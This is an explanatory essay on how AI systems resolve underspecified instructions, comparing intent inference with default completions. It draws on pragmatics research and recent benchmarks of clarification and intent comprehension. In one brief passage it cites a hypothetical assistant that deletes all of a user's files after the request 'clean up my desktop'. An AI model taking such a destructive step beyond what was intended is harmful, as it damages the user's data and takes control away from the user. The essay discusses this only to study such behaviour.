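# How AI systems resolve vague or underspecified instructions: inferring intent versus falling back on defaults

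## What is an underspecified instruction, and what can a system do with one?

"Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" is an underspecified instruction. It leaves out details that the right itinerary depends on, so many different itineraries would satisfy it. Whether the traveller needs a visa depends on their passport, which isn't specified. July is hot in most of the cities a first-time visitor would pick, which matters more to someone travelling with a toddler than to someone who plans to spend the week in museums. The budget is also missing, as is whether to visit two cities or five. A travel agent meeting the client in person could infer some of this by looking at them and ask about the rest. An AI system often has little beyond the sentence itself, and it must fill in the missing details to produce an itinerary.

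*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this request to illustrate a problem for software developers. In its example, an imagined travel chatbot has a page of standing instructions from the company that built it, which cover tone and bookings but not visas or weather. The chatbot replies with Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. Both the developer, in writing the instructions, and the user, in making the request, left things out.

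A language model, the core of such a chatbot, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions well. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can search the web, edit a file or send an email, then look at the outcome and choose the next step. The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as interpreting the available information and proposing actions, while the harness assembles the context and manages the use of tools. The model therefore can't fill a gap in an instruction with information that the harness never passes on, such as the traveller's nationality in a saved profile.

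### Ambiguity, missing information and vagueness

An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow two or more distinct readings. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could refer to the football team or the baseball team. Grammar can also create ambiguity. In "I saw a man with a telescope", an example from *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), either person may have the telescope. The possible readings are few, and another word or two would show which one is meant.

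An instruction has missing information when it leaves out a detail the system needs, even if its wording is clear. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) creates such cases by deleting details, for example by shortening "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?" The shorter question is easy to understand, but the weather tool still needs a location.

Words such as "short", "soon" and "expensive" are vague because they have no sharp boundary and need a standard from the context. Huang borrows an example from the linguist Christopher Kennedy: coffee beans at $1.50 a pound are not expensive by most people's standards and beans at $20 are, but people struggle to say whether beans at $9.25 are. Interpreting a vague word means finding a cut-off on a scale rather than choosing from a list of readings.

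A single real question can combine several of these. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) comes from a question in Natural Questions, a collection of searches people typed into Google. "Championship" could name several competitions, and the question gives no standard for "richest" and no year. The dataset's official answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is at least arguable if the asker meant the second tier of English football.

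*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together fail to single out one course of action. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. For example, "What is the weather?" is a complete question for a phone that has access to its location. People routinely leave out such details when they talk to each other, relying on common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share.

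Authors define underspecification and ambiguity differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Yang and colleagues use underspecification to mean the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, treat ambiguity as separate from underspecification. In their terms, an ambiguous request leaves it unclear which problem the user wants solved, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits facts about the case, as when a patient describes a symptom but leaves out a relevant test result. *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) assumes that a question is either incomplete or ambiguous but never both, though the richest-club question seems to be both.

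Huang and colleagues' *AM-Bench* also sorts gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do. In one task, the full instruction is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to give a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce. The broad sense of underspecification, which covers ambiguity, missing information and vagueness, is the most useful for studying how a system fills a gap, because the system has to fill the gap in all three cases.

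### How common it is

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle estimated how many questions are underspecified in question-answering datasets, which researchers use to test models against reference answers. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and all 824 from FRAMES. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, labelled each one as fully specified or underspecified from the question alone, without the background passages that some of the datasets include. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two datasets in between.

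The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Qwen3-4B was right on 71% of a test set of 855 questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that an author trained in linguistics had checked by hand. A labeller with this error rate could in principle flag 16% of a dataset that contained no underspecified questions. Some of its flags also look wrong. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The model marked it underspecified because accounts differ on how Liszt's father died, but the question itself isn't missing any information.

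In the same study, the researchers also had another model rewrite the flagged questions to close their gaps. GPT-4o's score for matching the reference answers then rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions and from 24.4% to 41.6% on FRAMES. Such gains would be expected if the gaps had been causing errors. However, the rewriting model had seen the reference answers, and a rewriter who knows the answer can make even a clear question easier. The researchers treat the gains as an upper bound.

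Benchmark questions are more specific than what people type into a chatbot. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 500 user questions from WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4o labelled more than 75% of them underspecified. The sample included only English questions of 15 to 100 characters, and short questions have less room for detail, so the share is probably lower across chatbot use as a whole. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets and found that most were open-ended and many were incomplete or depended on personal taste.

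Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks and reworded their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final wordings, the final version added information. Of these 176 first wordings, 45% lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. The participants shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt, so the study shows what kinds of information people leave out but not how often they do so.

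My own summary would be too neat if it picked one number.

### Four responses to a gap

When an instruction leaves a gap, a system can make a silent assumption, filling the gap without telling the user. For the China trip, it might give a three-city itinerary with mid-range hotels and no comment. It can also make a stated assumption, giving the same itinerary under a line such as "I have assumed a US passport and about $150 a night", which the user can correct in one message. It can also ask a clarifying question to settle an open point, or decline to proceed.

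Replies do not always fit neatly into one of the four. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had observed hedging, where a reply tries to cover several possibilities at once. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about documents, accepts a reply that points out the missing details, lays out several plausible interpretations or lists options, but counts a bare "I don't know" as a poor response. An agent that has changed nothing may have asked a sensible question or may have returned nothing, so *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates clarification, refusal, deferment and empty output.

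Wen and colleagues tested deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report on the findings. The agents usually went ahead without any sign of noticing that details were missing. When scope, terminology and preferences were all removed from the questions in one benchmark, an agent called Tongyi-DR did this in 92.8% of runs and asked the user in 1.2%. GPT-5.4 with search tools went ahead silently in 74.3% and asked in 18.1%. These proportions vary with the task, though. On a different benchmark, the agent DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half its runs.

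*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) compares how often a model asks questions with how often human annotators think it should. Without a prompt encouraging it to ask, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on 1.6% of the queries in one deliberately vague set and 2.0% in another. Two annotators, given 50 queries from each set, thought that at least 96% called for a question. They saw the complete query next to the vague one, so they knew exactly what was missing. This must have raised their figure, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of more than ninety percentage points.

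If a chatbot silently makes a wrong assumption, the user has to send a second message, but an agent that does so can do damage before anyone reads its reply. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says an agent should fill in details on its own, rather than always stop and ask, while carefully controlling the side effects.

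### Defaults and inferred intent

When a system makes an assumption to fill a gap in an instruction, it can choose the value in two ways. A default completion uses the value the system would supply for any user in any situation. An intent-driven completion uses a value inferred from evidence about what this user wants in this situation.

Write *u* for the words of the instruction, *e* for the evidence about the speaker and the situation that reaches the system, and *v* for the value that goes into the gap. A default depends on the words alone:

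*v* = d(*u*)

An intent-driven completion depends on the evidence as well:

*v* = g(*u*, *e*)

Suppose an earlier message mentioned that the traveller's daughter uses a wheelchair. The function g can then move the Great Wall visit to a section with step-free access, while d returns the same section with steps as it does for everyone else. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield different replies, and probabilities describe the difference more precisely. Under a default, P(*v* | *u*, *e*) = P(*v* | *u*) for every *e*, so the distribution of values stays the same whatever the evidence.

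Some defaults are very strong. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* had Llama 4 write a short article about "a well-known physicist" 100 times, and all 100 articles were about Stephen Hawking. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that most models answer in American English when the prompt asks only for English. Asking for British English shifts the output but doesn't always remove the American forms. Huang asked a Llama model "When did we become a unified country?", and it took "we" to mean the United States.

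A default can still vary with the wording. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audited answers to questions that named no country, on matters such as tax and labour law, and found that the country whose institutions the model assumed varied with the language of the question. Language is some evidence of where a person lives, but it is already part of *u*, so two people in different countries who type the same sentence will get the same assumption.

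A default can be a reasonable response to an underspecified instruction. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of tools for creative work, distinguishes users who have left a point open from users who have a specific answer in mind but have not stated it. The first group may have no preference to infer, so a tool can "default and edit", supplying its own value and letting the user change whatever does not suit. For the second group, the tool has to work out the answer the user already has in mind, and a default will match it only by luck.

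Luck of that kind is common because inference and defaults often give the same output. If *e* is empty, the best inference available is whatever most people who send those words want, which is also what a well-chosen default would supply. A traveller who had hoped for Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai will be pleased with the itinerary either way. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models often met requirements that the prompt had left out, but the results do not show whether they inferred those requirements or met them by default. A system can also reason carefully about a particular user and still get that user wrong.

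*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right option in 58% to 69% of medical cases when it had only the patient's opening information and could not ask questions. With the full information, it did so in 86% to 91%. The lower scores do not show how many correct answers came from reasoning about the patient and how many from picking the diagnosis that usually fits such a question.

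Wen and colleagues took a question about treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide and replaced the two names with "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base". DR Tulu's answer still discussed zeolites and sodium hydroxide, and its score against the original question rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Sodium hydroxide is one of the most common bases, so the agent could have chosen it no matter who asked.

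## How do people work out what a vague request means?

Two people are mending a car, and one of them says, "Can you pass me some screws?" The other hands over four. The speaker didn't give a number and, taken literally, only asked whether the helper was able to pass screws.

Most later work on how people work out what a speaker means builds on or argues with the philosopher Paul Grice's account. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) starts from the idea that a conversation is usually a joint effort with a purpose that the participants accept. Each expects the other to follow the cooperative principle by contributing what that purpose requires at that stage. He divides the principle into maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Relation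 is simply "be relevant", and Manner covers being clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought that the same expectations govern cooperation without words. In his example of a car repair, someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

A speaker can use these expectations to convey something without saying it, which Grice called an implicature. To recover it, the listener asks what the speaker must have in mind if the remark is to count as cooperative. For the screws, the reasoning could go like this:

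1. The mechanic asked whether the helper can pass some screws. The box is beside the helper and both can see it, so the mechanic already knows the answer.
2. Nothing suggests that the mechanic has stopped cooperating, so the question must have some other point. It makes sense if the mechanic wants the screws.
3. "Some" leaves the number open, but the panel they are refitting has four empty holes, which both can also see.
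4. A mechanic who wanted a different number would have had to mention it, since the helper could not have guessed it.
5. The mechanic can expect the helper to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it. The request is therefore for four screws.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice was the first to notice how widespread such cases are and to analyze them philosophically. Few helpers go through these steps consciously. Grice allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature intuitively, as long as an argument of this kind could replace the intuition. His theory therefore explains what would justify the helper's conclusion but doesn't describe the helper's actual thinking.

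### Why the inference can be cancelled

More information can cancel the inference that the mechanic wants four screws. If the mechanic adds, "I only want to check the thread," one screw will do, and the mechanic hasn't contradicted anything. The situation can also cancel the inference. If the mechanic is clearing the bench and sweeping loose parts into a tin, the four holes have no bearing on the request.

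A speaker can't cancel the literal meaning of a sentence in this way. In an example from *The Realization of Scalar Inferences* (Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino, 2013), someone who has said that some students are hardworking can add that in fact all of them are, but can't sensibly add that none are.

The difference arises because the helper inferred "four" from the words plus several assumptions, including that the mechanic was cooperating and that the purpose of the exchange was the repair. If one of these assumptions is false, the conclusion is no longer justified, but the meaning of the words doesn't change.

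An implicature can be hard to cancel in practice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, Fred asks whether Wilma's piano recital was a success, and she replies that lots of people left before the end. She can hardly take back the suggestion that it went badly, since that was her main point. Grice also noted that several explanations may fit a remark, which leaves the implicature indefinite. The mechanic might want four screws, or four and a spare, and the helper's reasoning doesn't settle which.

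### Defaults, or a fresh inference each time?

The inference to four screws depends on the four holes, an unusual feature of the situation. Other implicatures come with a particular wording in almost any context. Grice's example is "X is meeting a woman this evening", which normally suggests that she isn't X's wife, mother or sister. Much of the later argument concerns "some". "Some of the guests have arrived" usually suggests that not all of them have, although it would still be literally true if they all had. Linguists disagree about whether listeners add "not all" automatically or work it out from the context each time.

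The linguist Stephen Levinson takes the first view. He calls these additions presumptive meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the three rules of thumb that he thinks produce them:

- What isn't said, isn't. A speaker who says "some" had "all" available and didn't use it.
- What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified. "Three tea cups" means cups for drinking tea, not cups for storing tea leaves.
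- What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal. A roundabout description signals that something about the case is unusual.

The stereotype rule matters most for requests. A customer who asks for "a coffee" gets a hot drink in a cup, although the words could also describe a bag of beans.

In Levinson's view, these meanings apply unless something blocks them. Logicians can express this condition exactly with a default rule, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. The rule lets a reasoner who has established A conclude C as long as nothing known rules out B. For "some", A is that the speaker used the word, and B and C are both "not all". If the reasoner later learns that all the guests have arrived, they must withdraw the conclusion.

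Levinson's argument for defaults is that they save time. People articulate words slowly, so communication speeds up if listeners can fill in the usual meaning at once. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, doubt that the saving is real. Their objection can be written as a small calculation. Let *a* be the cost of drawing a default inference, *b* the cost of cancelling it, *c* the cost of working out the same meaning from context, and *p* the share of occasions on which that meaning is wrong. A listener with defaults pays *a* every time and *b* when the default fails. A listener without them pays *c* only when the inference is needed. Defaults are then cheaper on average when

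*a* + *pb* < (1 − *p*)*c*

If the default is almost always right, it only has to take less effort than inference from context. If it fails a third of the time, *a* + *b*/3 has to be less than 2*c*/3, where *a* is the effort of applying the default, *b* the effort of undoing it, and *c* the effort of inference from context. That condition is much harder to satisfy. The calculation understates the effort of a listener without defaults, because it leaves out the effort of noticing that an inference is needed. Still, it shows that the value of a default depends on how often it fails, and Noveck and Sperber knew of no statistics on that.

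Sperber and Deirdre Wilson founded relevance theory, the main rival to Levinson's account. According to the theory, words are evidence of what the speaker means, and listeners look for an interpretation that makes the remark worth their attention in the circumstances. Noveck and Sperber give the example of a couple, Jane and Henry, who are expecting dinner guests. Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert when guests begin to arrive. When Jane calls out that some of the guests have arrived, he sets off, and it makes no difference to him whether she means one guest or all of them. In another version, Henry is cooking and will put the fish in the oven only when everyone is there. He takes "some" to mean "not all" in this version because what he should do next depends on it. On this theory, there was no default to cancel in the first version, since Henry never had a reason to think "not all".

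Other theorists have kept defaults but let them depend on the situation. François Recanati compares understanding an utterance to perceiving an object, because the listener uses context without consciously reasoning from it. Kasia Jaszczolt's Default Semantics (later Default Discourse Semantics) also includes automatic meanings, some of which come from social and cultural knowledge. For example, people who hear that the baby cried and the mother picked it up take the woman to be the baby's own mother. Recanati and Jaszczolt use "default" for a meaning reached without conscious inference, rather than one that stays the same in every context.

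### Timing the inference

Levinson's account and relevance theory make opposite predictions about which reading of "some" takes longer. In Levinson's account, listeners infer "not all" by default, so reading "some" as "some and possibly all" should take longer because they have to cancel that inference. In relevance theory, listeners infer "not all" only when they need it, so the "not all" reading should be slower, at least when the context doesn't help.

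Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". The sentence is true if "some" allows "all" and false if it means "not all", so a participant's answer shows which reading they used. Noveck and Sperber summarise the results. In one experiment, 22 people were told which reading to use and did the task under both. Correct answers took about 0.8 seconds with "some and possibly all" and about 1.4 seconds with "some but not all". In another, participants chose their own reading. About 60% answered "false", and those answers took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 for "true". Bott and Noveck also varied the time allowed, and 72% of participants answered "true" when they had 0.9 seconds to respond, compared with 56% when they had three seconds. People under time pressure were less likely to add "not all", the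 opposite of what Levinson's account implies.

These times include more than the inference, though. A participant who takes "some" to mean "not all" also has to check a negative claim about elephants. In *Adjectival polarity and the processing of scalar inferences*, van Tiel and Pankratz (2021) attribute the delay to the difficulty of checking negative information. Researchers even disagree about whether a "false" answer depends on the inference at all. In *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, Kissine and De Brabanter (2023) argue that it doesn't, while Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott defend the link in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*.

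Reading times avoid some of this trouble because readers don't have to judge anything true or false. Breheny, Katsos and Williams (2006) found that people read "some of his relatives" more slowly in stories that invited the "not all" reading. Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino noticed that those stories had already mentioned the relatives, and that the awkward repetition could have slowed readers down by itself. So they wrote 48 short stories in which the two contexts differed by only one word. In one context, Mary asks whether *all* of John's relatives are staying in his apartment, and in the other she asks whether *any* of them are. John answers that some of them are and that the rest will be in a hotel.

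The 28 participants read "some of them" equally fast in both versions. They read "the rest" faster after the question with "all", which suggests that they had already inferred that some relatives were staying elsewhere. The inference therefore depended on the context, which counts against an automatic default, but it didn't cause a measurable delay. The study had a calculated 98% chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one in the earlier study, but it could have missed a smaller one.

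Eye-tracking studies, which have used actual requests, also conflict. In experiments by Huang and Snedeker, participants followed instructions such as "Point to the girl who has some of the socks". They settled on the right girl 200 to 400 milliseconds after hearing "all" or a number, but needed 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds after "some". Grodner and colleagues used a similar method and came to the opposite conclusion. Degen and Tanenhaus (2014), in *Processing Scalar Implicature*, think the disagreement arose from the other expressions listeners had in mind. If a speaker has been saying "two of the socks", "some" becomes an odd way to refer to two.

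Degen and Tanenhaus showed people a machine with 13 gumballs, dropped some of them into a lower chamber, and asked how natural it was to say "You got some of the gumballs". People rated "some" less natural for one to three gumballs than for six to eight. The ratings for small sets fell further when other statements in the experiment used exact numbers. In a later experiment, these ratings predicted how quickly people responded. Degen and Tanenhaus conclude that listeners draw an inference faster and more firmly when the wording and context support it more. I find this the most convincing explanation of the conflicting results, since it doesn't require either reading of "some" to come first every time.

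The experiments count most strongly against defaults that ignore context. They don't show that people reason afresh about every gap in a request. Someone taking an order for three tea cups, for example, doesn't deliberate about tea leaves. Relying on defaults is therefore not unique to machines. But people usually drop a default when evidence about the speaker or the situation points against it, whereas a default completion in the strict sense stays the same despite such evidence.

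### Common ground and what speakers leave out

The helper could work out that "some screws" meant four only because both people could see the holes and each knew that the other could. Grice held that a listener can work out an implicature only if the relevant facts are available to both participants and both know or assume that they are. If the mechanic is under the car and doesn't know that the helper can see the panel, "some screws" is a poor choice of words, even if the helper guesses right.

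The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed this condition into a general picture of conversation, in which an assertion is a proposal to add something to the participants' common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied where common ground comes from. People can rely on belonging to the same community, on perceiving the same scene, or on what they have already said to each other. Two mechanics know what their trade considers a normal screw, can both see the panel, and remember the last job, while a system that receives only the typed sentence may have little beyond the trade knowledge.

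Common ground explains why cooperative speakers leave so much out. Under the maxim of Quantity, they should not give more information than the listener needs, and stating the obvious can mislead. If the mechanic asked for "four screws, one for each of the four holes", the helper might wonder whether there were other holes. Speakers therefore tend to leave out details they expect the listener to work out, so the listener can also learn from what they omit.

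Speakers can also leave out details for other reasons. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less precise than the plan requires, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A speaker may also leave a detail out because any value would do. The listener has to judge which explanation is most probable.

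### Inference as reasoning about the speaker

The Rational Speech Acts model puts Grice's reasoning into Bayesian form. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps, where *w* is a possible state of the world and *u* is an utterance:

Literal listener: P(*w* | *u*) ∝ L(*u*, *w*)

Speaker: P(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · U(*u*, *w*))

Pragmatic listener: P(*w* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *w*) · P(*w*)

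The literal listener knows only what words conventionally mean, so L(*u*, *w*) is 1 if *u* is true in *w* and 0 if it isn't. The speaker prefers utterances with high utility U, usually those that would lead the literal listener to the true state. β sets how consistently the speaker chooses the utterance with the highest utility. The pragmatic listener infers which state would have led such a speaker to say *u*.

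Their example is "I ate some of the cookies". Suppose there were four cookies, Alice ate at least one, each number is equally likely, and she can say only "some" or "all". "Some" is true in all four states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/4. "All" is true in only one, so it identifies that state for certain. Let U be the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state, and set β to 1. If Alice ate all four, she will choose between "some" and "all" in the ratio 1/4 to 1, and so say "some" 20% of the time. If she ate fewer, "some" is her only true option. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener's probability that she ate all four is

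0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.06

It was 0.25 before she spoke. So the model produces "some but not all" as a strong expectation, which further evidence can overturn without any special rule for cancelling it.

The same reasoning applies when the speaker leaves a word out. Suppose someone is directing a partner who is building a tower from red and blue blocks, a kind of task that researchers also use to test language models. The last block was red, the next is equally likely to be either colour, and the instruction is "Add a block." A cooperative speaker omits the colour 90% of the time when the next block matches the last one, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Given that the speaker named no colour, the probability of a match is

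(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The listener should be 90% sure that the speaker wants another red block. If the speaker instead omits the colour at random, at some rate *r* that is the same for both colours, the calculation becomes

(*r* × 0.5) / (*r* × 0.5 + *r* × 0.5) = 0.5

The omission then carries no information, however often it happens. A builder whose default is "same colour as before" would add a red block in both cases. It would be right 90% of the time with the cooperative speaker and half the time with the random one.

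Real listeners may not know which kind of speaker they have, so how much they can infer from an omitted colour depends on how likely they think the speaker is to be random. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, and the random speaker omits the colour half the time. The chance of an omission is then 0.7 when the colours match and 0.3 when they don't, so the listener should be 70% sure of a match.

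Bayesian models of this kind have had considerable success in explaining vagueness, figurative language and several sorts of implicature, according to Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*. They also point out that the models are limited in practice because they need a list of the things the speaker could have said or meant, which researchers commonly write by hand. Such a list is easy to write when the options are two colours, but harder when they are all the possible itineraries for a week in China.

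### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues applied the model to people telling an agent what to do. Participants played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value was the sum of the points for its colour and its texture. The guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth one point". Some tourists would visit only the patch in front of them, while others would go on to one or three more patches that the guide couldn't see.

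The number of patches, *H*, determines how much the guide should care about later choices. In the model, the value of an utterance is

U = (1/*H*) · U(present patch) + (1 − 1/*H*) · U(future patches)

An instruction is the surest way to get the present choice right, which is all that matters when the tourist visits only one patch. On longer trips, a description becomes more useful because the tourist can apply it at later patches. The 99 participants left after exclusions generally favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

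The researchers then fed the 2,772 utterances to simulated listeners and calculated how well each would choose across all possible patches. A literal listener earned 0.79 points per choice on average. A pragmatic listener, which inferred both the mushroom values and how far ahead the guide was thinking, earned 0.94. A listener that assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch earned 0.83.

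Pragmatic inference added an average of 0.42 points for the 1,203 instructions but lost about 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. A literal listener told to take the spotted green mushroom learns nothing about other mushrooms, so it chooses at random in a patch without one. A pragmatic listener infers from the guide's choice that spots or greenness are probably valuable, and uses this in the next patch.

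A description already contains the general information, so there was less to gain. The small loss probably came from a mistaken assumption about the guides. The model's speaker is designed only to improve the tourist's score and will exaggerate to do so, for example by saying a spot is worth two points when it is worth one. The human guides almost always told the truth, even when exaggerating would have helped, so the pragmatic listener did not take some values literally when it should have.

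## How can we tell whether a gap was filled from the user's intent or from a default?

Inference and defaults often produce the same reply, so a good reply doesn't show which one the system used. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) describes this as the central difficulty in measuring whether a model understands its users. Only cases where the default differs from what the user intended can show which one the system used. If the two differ in only 10% of a test's cases, a system that always uses the default still scores 90%, which could easily pass for good understanding.

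Tests often contain no cases that show how a program filled a gap. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 programming tasks, each with one deliberate gap and two reference programs that fill it differently. A typical gap is whether the "n-th term" of a sequence counts from zero or one. Three language models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the sets, every test gave the same result on both reference programs, so a program that passes such a set could have filled the gap either way.

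### Keep the request fixed and change the context

A default stays the same whatever the evidence, so a researcher can test for one by giving the system the same request in two contexts that call for different ways of filling the gap and checking whether its choice changes.

In an invented example, a traveller tells an assistant, "Book me a room for the conference," and the hotel offers a cheap rate and a more expensive refundable one. In one context, the traveller has mentioned that the dates might change, and in the other, their employer pays only for the cheapest rate. A survey shows what people in each situation want, and the model handles the request many times in each context.

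| Context | People who want the refundable rate | Runs in which the model books it |
|---|---|---|
| The dates might change | 90% | 90% |
| The employer pays only for the cheapest rate | 10% | 85% |

In the first context, the model seems to understand travellers perfectly. But between the two contexts its choices shift by only 5 points, where people's wishes shift by 80:

(0.90 − 0.85) / (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 0.06

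The model made about 6% of the change that the context called for, so its success in the first context came almost entirely from a default. Even the 5-point difference may be chance, since its standard error is about 4.7 points with 100 runs per context.

An average score could hide all this. Suppose nine in ten test cases use the first context, and the model can't tell apart travellers in the same context. It would then book what the traveller wants 76% of the time. A system that always booked the refundable rate would do better, at 82%. One that booked the refundable rate in the first context and the cheap one in the second would reach 90%. The average puts only 8 points between a system that uses the context and one that ignores it, while their shifts are 100 points and zero. (A shift of more than 80 is no fault here, since it gives the majority what they want in each context.)

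*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used a benchmark called AmbiBench. Each sentence in the benchmark fits two classification tasks. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so a label of X could refer to either. People and models saw two labelled examples that fitted both tasks, then labelled a third sentence. One version of the instruction named the feature to look for, and the other replaced its name with "category withheld".

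When the instruction named the feature, people were almost always right, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, but the other models did poorly. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. However, people scored 100% on negation without being told to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people more than other features do. If so, the participants had a default that happened to match the intended task. In another experiment, people and models had to infer the task from a growing list of up to 20 labelled examples. text-davinci-002 outperformed the human participants, although every model fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner.

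AmbiBench had only two candidate tasks, and its informative instruction stated the answer outright. Later work has used contexts that only hint at the answer. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question fixed and varied the scene around it. When a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host beside an open window, the guest probably wants the window closed. Models chose among five readings, including the one people would give the question with no context. On 400 hard items, 12 models scored between 45% (GPT-5-Nano) and 67% (o3), while people averaged 88%. The researchers chose the hard items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, which exaggerates the gap. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

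A model's answer may stay the same for reasons other than a default. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found signs that models keep using a salient reading of a question even after the intended reading has been specified, possibly because they can't answer the question under that other reading. A fair test therefore has to check that the system can give the correct answer under each reading when asked explicitly.

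### Keep the intent fixed and change the wording

Kunievsky and Evans vary the words instead. A traveller at an airport might ask for the quickest route to Terminal B, or ask whether there are any shortcuts, and should get the same help. To define intent comprehension, they write τ(*p*) for the true intent behind a prompt *p*, and π(· | *p*) for the probability distribution over the model's responses. A model comprehends intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts *p*₁ and *p*₂:

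Consistency: if τ(*p*₁) = τ(*p*₂), then π(· | *p*₁) = π(· | *p*₂)

Sensitivity: if τ(*p*₁) ≠ τ(*p*₂), then π(· | *p*₁) ≠ π(· | *p*₂)

Under the strict version of the test, a model fails if rewording a prompt without changing its intent makes the model slightly more likely to write "3" instead of "three". A relaxed version therefore adds an evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent and assigns each response a value. Only the distributions of these values have to match across prompts with the same intent. A still looser version lets the distributions differ by up to a tolerance ε.

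Their measure divides the variance in a model's answers according to its source. The answers are numbers, *v*, scaled so that the total variance within a subject area is 1. For an intent *I* and a prompt *p* that expresses it:

Intent sensitivity: IS = Var(E[*v* | *I*])

Articulation sensitivity: AS = E[Var(E[*v* | *p*] | *I*)]

Model uncertainty: MU = E[Var(*v* | *p*)]

IS is the share of variance that comes from changes in what the user wants, and AS is the share that comes from rewording the same request. MU is the variation that remains when the model answers one prompt repeatedly. The three add up to 1. Two summary figures follow from them, the meaningful variability share (MVS) and the intent comprehension index (ICI):

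MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

ICI = 2 · MVS · IS / (MVS + IS)

A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. A model with IS of 0.5, AS of 0.2 and MU of 0.3 has an MVS of 0.71 and an ICI of 0.59. A model with IS of 0.2, AS of 0.05 and MU of 0.75 has a higher MVS (0.80) but a lower ICI (0.32). Its MVS is higher only because its answers hardly change with anything in the prompt.

For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different details, such as a different income in a tax question, and each version counted as a different intent. The researchers produced 10 paraphrases by translating the questions through several languages and back into English. Five models answered each prompt 25 times, producing 1,772,492 responses.

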